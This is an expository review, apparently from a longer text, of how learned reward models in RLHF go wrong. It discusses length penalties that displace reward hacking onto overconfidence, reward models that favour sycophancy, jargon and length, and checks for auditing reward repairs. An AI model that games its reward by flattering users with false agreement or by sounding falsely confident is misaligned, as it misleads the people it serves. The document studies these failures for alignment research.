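In the first row, the policy's long answers tend to be less accurate, so rewarding length had lowered accuracy. In the second, its short answers sound more confident, so confidence rises when length stops earning reward. In the third, its long answers tend to be more accurate, perhaps because they include the working. The reward model, the repair and the audit data are the same in all three cases, so the audit results are too. Even experts who knew the true reward of every audit answer couldn't predict the outcome from that data alone.

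The proof requires audit data that differs from the starting policy's outputs. If the team samples the audit data from the starting policy, it can weight each response by $e^{\beta r}$ to estimate what training will do. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Audits are still useful for rejecting bad reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted policy quality fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. They also prove that measuring the true reward and all the worthless features in both policies' outputs is enough to classify a repair. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but the true reward is hard to measure in practice.

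### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for displacement in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The table shows averages over four random seeds for each setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
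| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but with the strongest penalty, the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly and was slightly more confident in its answers. Training without a penalty changed neither figure much, so the penalty caused both changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly. A team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success.

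The researchers classify this as harmful displacement from length to confidence. A plausible reason is that hedging takes more words and reward models already tend to penalise it. But the researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 of which came from the fall in accuracy, so overcorrection could explain most of the harm. The researchers also did not match the size of the penalty to the reward model's measured length bias, so it may have been too strong.

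The size of the loss is uncertain too. With the strongest penalty, the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 29% to 52%. Sampling 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points in either direction, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

Shinoda and colleagues' results may include a smaller case of displacement. When they subtracted length from one reward model, the trained policy's responses became shorter, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response. Exclamation marks did not increase with another reward model, and the paper gives no margin of error.

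### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to certify success. For five of them, measured output quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five failures appeared in the researchers' own tests. One of these tests was of the intervention by Fein and colleagues, which some of the same researchers developed. It improved the chosen responses for four of five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

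Another 12 reported better outputs but did not measure enough other features to rule out displacement. The remaining 13 either did not measure the repair's effect on output quality or did not separate it from the effects of other changes. Many of these repairs may have worked, but none of the 30 papers measured confidence in the trained policy's outputs, although a length penalty could easily affect it.

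### Checking the repaired reward

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of checks that a developer can turn into a checklist:

1. Before training, list the features to measure. Include the repaired feature, length, confidence, sycophancy and any other suspects found in the reward model.
2. From the same starting policy, train one policy on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, with several seeds for each.
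3. Measure every listed feature and correctness in both policies' answers to new prompts. Judge correctness with an answer key or careful experts, not with either reward model.
4. Compare the spread of scores under the two rewards. If the repair narrowed every score gap, a worthless feature might become rarer only because optimisation was weaker.
5. If correctness falls, try the repair at lower strengths. If a weaker version improves correctness, the original one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.
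6. Repeat the comparison from a second starting policy, preferably from a different model family.

The repair passes if the target feature becomes less common, correctness does not fall and the other features vary no more than they do between seeds. For the health chatbot, the team might find that unnecessary citations have disappeared but that answers now mention unnamed "leading doctors" instead. An audit that only counted citations would miss this displacement.

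With four seeds, two rewards and two starting policies, the full check takes 16 training runs. Best-of-N sampling is a first step that takes less compute, because it needs no training and both rewards can score the same responses. With 500 prompts and 64 responses to each, the team needs 32,000 responses from each starting policy. But best-of-N only chooses among responses that the starting policy already produces, so it may miss problems that appear during longer training.

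Judging whether answers are correct may cost more than the computing. To distinguish 56% accuracy from 52% by two standard errors, the team needs about 1,240 judged answers from each policy, before allowing for differences between seeds. Judging that many is cheap with an answer key but expensive if doctors have to read every answer.

The checks can still miss displacement onto a feature that nobody listed, or a bias that the experts share with the annotators. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as when answers to simple questions become longer and answers to difficult ones become shorter. The result applies only to the strength of optimisation tested, so a team that later trains for longer or with a weaker KL penalty has to run the checks again.

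## Which causes matter most in text generation

A cause of wrong rewards can matter because it is common, because it explains much of the reward model's error, or because it does great harm once a policy trains against the reward. Causes can rank differently on these three measures. Suppose that annotators overrate answers with lists by 0.3 points and that half of a policy's answers contain a list. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 rhymes, that no labelled answer does, and that the reward model happens to overrate rhyming answers by 4 points. If nothing else affects the reward, training changes the policy as follows.

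| | Lists | Rhyming answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers before training | 50% | 0.1% |
| Average error added to the reward | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Share after training at $\beta = 1$ | 57% | 5% |
| Share after training at $\beta = 2$ | 65% | 75% |

The annotators' preference for lists causes nearly all of the average error before training, and at $\beta = 1$ lists also spread slightly more than rhymes. At $\beta = 2$, however, three quarters of the answers rhyme. A team that ranked its problems by average error would have corrected the preference for lists and left the larger problem, rhyming, unfixed.

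In real data, too, the most common errors are not necessarily the most harmful. The audit by Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of the examples in HH-RLHF, but errors that favour no particular feature mostly just weaken the reward. By contrast, wrong labels made up only 0.05% of the data in the first Sudoku experiment, yet they ruined the generator.

No published experiment seems to vary label errors, example selection and coverage together. Pang and colleagues show that each cause alone can make a learned reward go wrong, but their three Sudoku experiments do not show which cause matters most, because each used an extreme version of its fault. They say they wanted to show that such failures exist, and they leave open how easily the failures arise in practice.

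A proper comparison would need eight versions of one dataset, one for each combination of annotators' or experts' labels, selected or random pairs, and full or partial coverage. Four seeds per version would require training 32 policies. So far, the evidence comes from studies of particular features and supports two rival accounts. In the first, reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their data. In the second, they learn people's preferences fairly accurately, but those preferences favor the wrong things.

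### The case for exaggeration

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that exaggeration is an important cause. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. The questions about length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that state an opinion, and for vagueness they mostly used researchers' questions about language processing. GPT-4o wrote a matched pair of answers to each question, and four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored them. Three people also judged each pair, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average.

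On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. These correspond to win rates of roughly 44% and 68%, because the correlation for a yes-or-no feature is twice the win rate minus one when the pairs are in random order.

The researchers also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The trained models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of matched pairs, so they seem to have amplified a moderate preference for structure in the labels.

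Part of this contrast would appear even if the reward models had learned the labels perfectly. Suppose jargon wins 54.4% of otherwise even pairs. A model that fits this rate exactly gives jargon an advantage of log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points. In pairs that differ only in jargon, the version with jargon then wins 100% of the time. The correlation is 1, compared with about 0.09 in the labels, even though the model hasn't exaggerated the preference. Exaggeration would show up as a score gap larger than 0.18, but neither the skew rate nor the correlation measures the size of the gap.

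The difference in sign is harder to dismiss. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of matched pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. Jargon may be spuriously correlated with quality, appearing in better answers in the training data but adding nothing when a rewriter inserts it. The choice of judges may also have mattered. GPT-4o had instructions to write jargon for a technically proficient audience, but the judges were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

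### Who labelled the training data

People made few of the choices in the training data, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices as human. The data comes from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which assembled about 82,000 pairs of responses from public sources. People compared the responses in HelpSteer2, which supplied 9% of the pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73%, and GPT-4 labelled 10%.

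The remaining 8% came from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples. Liu and colleagues list its annotators as human, but *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 checked the training responses and people audited only a sample of 500 items. Liu and colleagues then formed the pairs using a rule that ranks refusal higher for harmful prompts and compliance higher for harmless ones. The four reward models used a later version of the full dataset with about 77,000 pairs, of which people had still compared about 9%.

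The 65.5% preference for structure is therefore mostly ArmoRM's. The study shows that reward models trained largely on another model's labels disagree with a new group of people, but it cannot show that they exaggerated the preferences of the people who labelled their data. The exaggeration might have happened earlier, when ArmoRM was trained, or there might have been none.

Example selection also affected this dataset. Each pair labelled by ArmoRM combined the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five responses, which can make features that add no value to a response better predictors of the label. Half of these pairs were about mathematics. Liu and colleagues also lowered ArmoRM's scores for responses from smaller models because it seemed to overrate them. They kept only the adversarial safety examples that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This improved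 the safety score with little loss elsewhere, but it also removed the examples most likely to correct that model's mistakes. A bias in the finished reward models could come from ArmoRM's labels, from these selection steps or from both.

### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new examples. They found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same, so each new pair trained the model to score the feature lower. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, and for structure and jargon they also added some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

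Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The table shows the change in miscalibration for each feature and the agreement among the three judges.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
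| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 77.3% |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 74.1% |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 80.7% |

All of the average improvement came from vagueness and jargon. The changes for the other features, including the apparently worse results for structure and sycophancy, could be due to chance. Worse results for those two would not be surprising, though, because the new pairs always penalised the feature, while people's preference for structure was about as strong as the reward models' and people chose the sycophantic version more often than the models did. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, so the largest improvement depends on the judgments of people who knew what the study was about.

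On length and sycophancy, the judges agreed no more than they would have by voting at random. A unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one split as 67%, so three random votes would average 75%. If nobody can predict which version of a particular pair people will prefer, a reward model does best by always choosing the kind of version that people usually prefer. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, so even this model would have a miscalibration rate of about 34% for length. For sycophancy, where people were split about evenly, the rate would be close to 50%. Much of the miscalibration on these two features may therefore be noise in the human verdicts.

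A few hundred examples can change a learned reward's preferences for jargon and vagueness. This doesn't show what caused them, because the same examples would offset a bias whether it came from wrong labels, skewed selection or the base model.

### The case against human preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports the other account. It describes pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which response is more truthful or more empathetic, and uses these features to predict which response people chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. All else equal, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's beliefs or if it was truthful.

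If a short list of features predicts human choices about as well as a large reward model does, the reward model may become sycophantic without exaggerating anything. This would also fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured false agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts. But a regression can't show whether people like agreement for its own sake, because users are often right, and a response that agrees with a correct user is usually the better one.

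*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates these cases. A language model rated how strongly each response agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
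| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer flattery. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so most of the labels favoring agreement may be correct. A reward model that does not distinguish valid claims from invalid ones could still learn to reward agreement, and the mix of prompts would then be the cause. In Chatbot Arena, however, users strongly preferred agreement even when their moral claims were invalid. This looks like a shared preference that produces wrong labels, although the datasets also differ in their responses and instructions.

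As in the worthless compliment example, a weak average preference can still do harm after training. Among HH-RLHF pairs whose responses differed in agreement, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time, a log-odds of 0.35. If the reward model applied that advantage to every prompt, training at $\beta = 10$ would raise the share of the policy's answers that falsely agree from 10% to 79%. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns nothing about when agreement is appropriate, so it describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

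Sycophancy also comes from sources other than human labels. In the same study, the researchers trained policies using a language model judge that applied different marking schemes. Schemes that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 3.0 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than schemes that suppressed them. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question added 7.0 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. The researchers did not train a policy on the human preferences, so these effects can't be ranked against the effect of the labels. Reward models can also inherit preferences from pretraining.

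Neither account explains every feature. Human taste is a poor explanation for the reward models' tolerance of jargon, because people disliked jargon in matched pairs. It is a good explanation for the models' preference for structure, which people shared, but that preference is a fault only if more careful evaluators would disagree with the crowdworkers. The explanation for agreement depends on the dataset.

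### Length as a test case

Length has received more study than any other feature, and researchers have tried to separate people's preferences from the reward model's mistakes. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. Always picking the longer response would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, which contains people's comparisons of long answers to questions; 59.6% in Stack, which contains technical answers that users had voted on; and 63.1% in RLCD, which contains conversations with automatically generated labels.

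The effect on the policies was much larger. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average output length from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted outputs into groups of similar length and measured the improvement within each group. Only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. They used language models to compare each trained policy with its starting point.

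| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The judges may have favoured length themselves, but length alone didn't determine their choices. The longest of eight samples from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these responses were longer than those of the policy trained on length alone. By this measure, the learned rewards were almost no better than rewarding length alone.

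These results are better evidence of exaggeration than a count of wins in matched pairs, because they include the size of the reward. On WebGPT, training raised the reward by 0.82, nearly all of it from length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large corresponds to a 69% preference, but the labels favoured the longer response only 55.7% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since the responses in labelled pairs may have differed by fewer than the 130 tokens that training added.

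The researchers suggest how this could happen. The reward models barely distinguished the responses in most training pairs. When they were confident, their preferences mostly followed response length, as did most of their confident mistakes. This fits Wu's finding that random label errors strengthened the correlation with length, so such errors may matter more than they first appear to.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether imbalanced labels cause rewards to favor length by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained policy wrote shorter answers than it had before training, and they won 57% of comparisons with answers from a policy trained on the original data. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels could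 not have been its main cause there. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, interpret such losses as a sign that preferences about length are partly genuine. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a short one. When Bu and colleagues balanced WebGPT by length, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. The reward model's error rate rose from 19% to 44% on pairs they call length-sensitive and fell from 64% to 37% on those they call length-neutral.

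This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels helped define the groups. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model that stops relying on length will score worse on pairs where the longer response won, even if annotators chose it by mistake. Overall accuracy has the same problem, since a model scores higher if it repeats the annotators' bias. Balancing also leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

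Their own method is more informative. It calculates the reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $q$ is a quality score trained to be unrelated to length, $\ell$ is a length score, and $w$ depends only on the prompt. This reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to −0.02 and slightly raised accuracy, to 63.2%. If length had been a reliable sign of quality for all prompts, removing the correlation should have lowered accuracy. The result suggests that some prompts do call for longer answers and that the ordinary reward model applied the preference too widely.

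GPT-4o's comparisons of the trained policies support the same interpretation. The policy from the adjustable reward model won 37% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary one and lost 28%. The policy from balanced data won 25% against that same policy and lost 45%. Balancing had cut the average answer to 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting policy. If GPT-4o is biased toward long answers, that would also explain some of this difference.

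Two experiments point to the choice of examples as a cause. In one, Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the preferred response was written for the prompt and the other was written for a different prompt. They kept all the existing labels, but on WebGPT the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose by one point. The new examples gave the reward model something other than length to learn. Policies trained with it gave much shorter answers on WebGPT but not on the other datasets.

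*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* combines pairs with similar content but different lengths and pairs with similar lengths but different content. It reports less length bias and more concise outputs. This might explain why the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues did little to reduce length bias, since their new pairs taught the model to penalise length without teaching it what to reward instead.

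Length bias seems to have several causes. Annotators modestly prefer longer answers, and are sometimes right to. Noisy labels and a lack of useful contrasts then let the reward model rely too heavily on length, and training a policy on that reward makes its answers much longer.

### Translation, summarisation and chat

In the translation experiments by Pang and colleagues, the choice of training examples explains the translators' odd habits better than annotation errors do. Nothing suggests that the experts who marked the Chinese-English data liked ellipses. The habit also changed between runs. One translator overused ellipses, another overused "conduct", and a third often wrote "in accordance with". If the annotators had shared a taste for one of these features, every run should have favoured it. The variation suggests that the labels failed to lower the scores of several harmless-looking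 features, and that the one each translator learned to overuse was a matter of chance. The repetition in the German-English translator is consistent with a gap in what the training examples covered.

The question that annotators answer can strongly affect the length of generated text. In summarisation, a reward that measured only faithfulness to the source shrank summaries to one or two tokens. In chat, rewards for general helpfulness usually lengthen the output. For example, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 chat responses with a reward model trained on human preferences and found that longer ones tended to score much higher. The difference in questions can explain both results, which a universal preference for long text can't.

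Coverage may also matter more in summarisation than in chat. The off-policy correction by Ackermann and colleagues helped more with summarisation than with a chatbot task, although much of the gain may have come from its changing KL penalty.

Chat provides the best evidence for shared preferences. Experts can check a translation against its source text, which limits how far taste can affect their verdict. A personal question has many acceptable replies, so annotators must rely more on tone, length and agreement. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, preferred replies that agreed with invalid moral claims. Technical questions lie in between. On Stack, about half of the gain in reward came from something other than length, perhaps because voters could often tell whether an answer worked.

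The comparison between tasks has a serious weakness, because the researchers looked for different things. Pang and colleagues used small models trained for a single task and searched for words and patterns that dominated the output. Studies of chat mostly started with a list of suspected stylistic biases and used large models that already wrote fluent text. A translation system built on a large model might never start repeating phrases, and its remaining faults might come more from annotators' taste. Chat also has coverage failures, as Meta found when version 12 of its character model lowered engagement.
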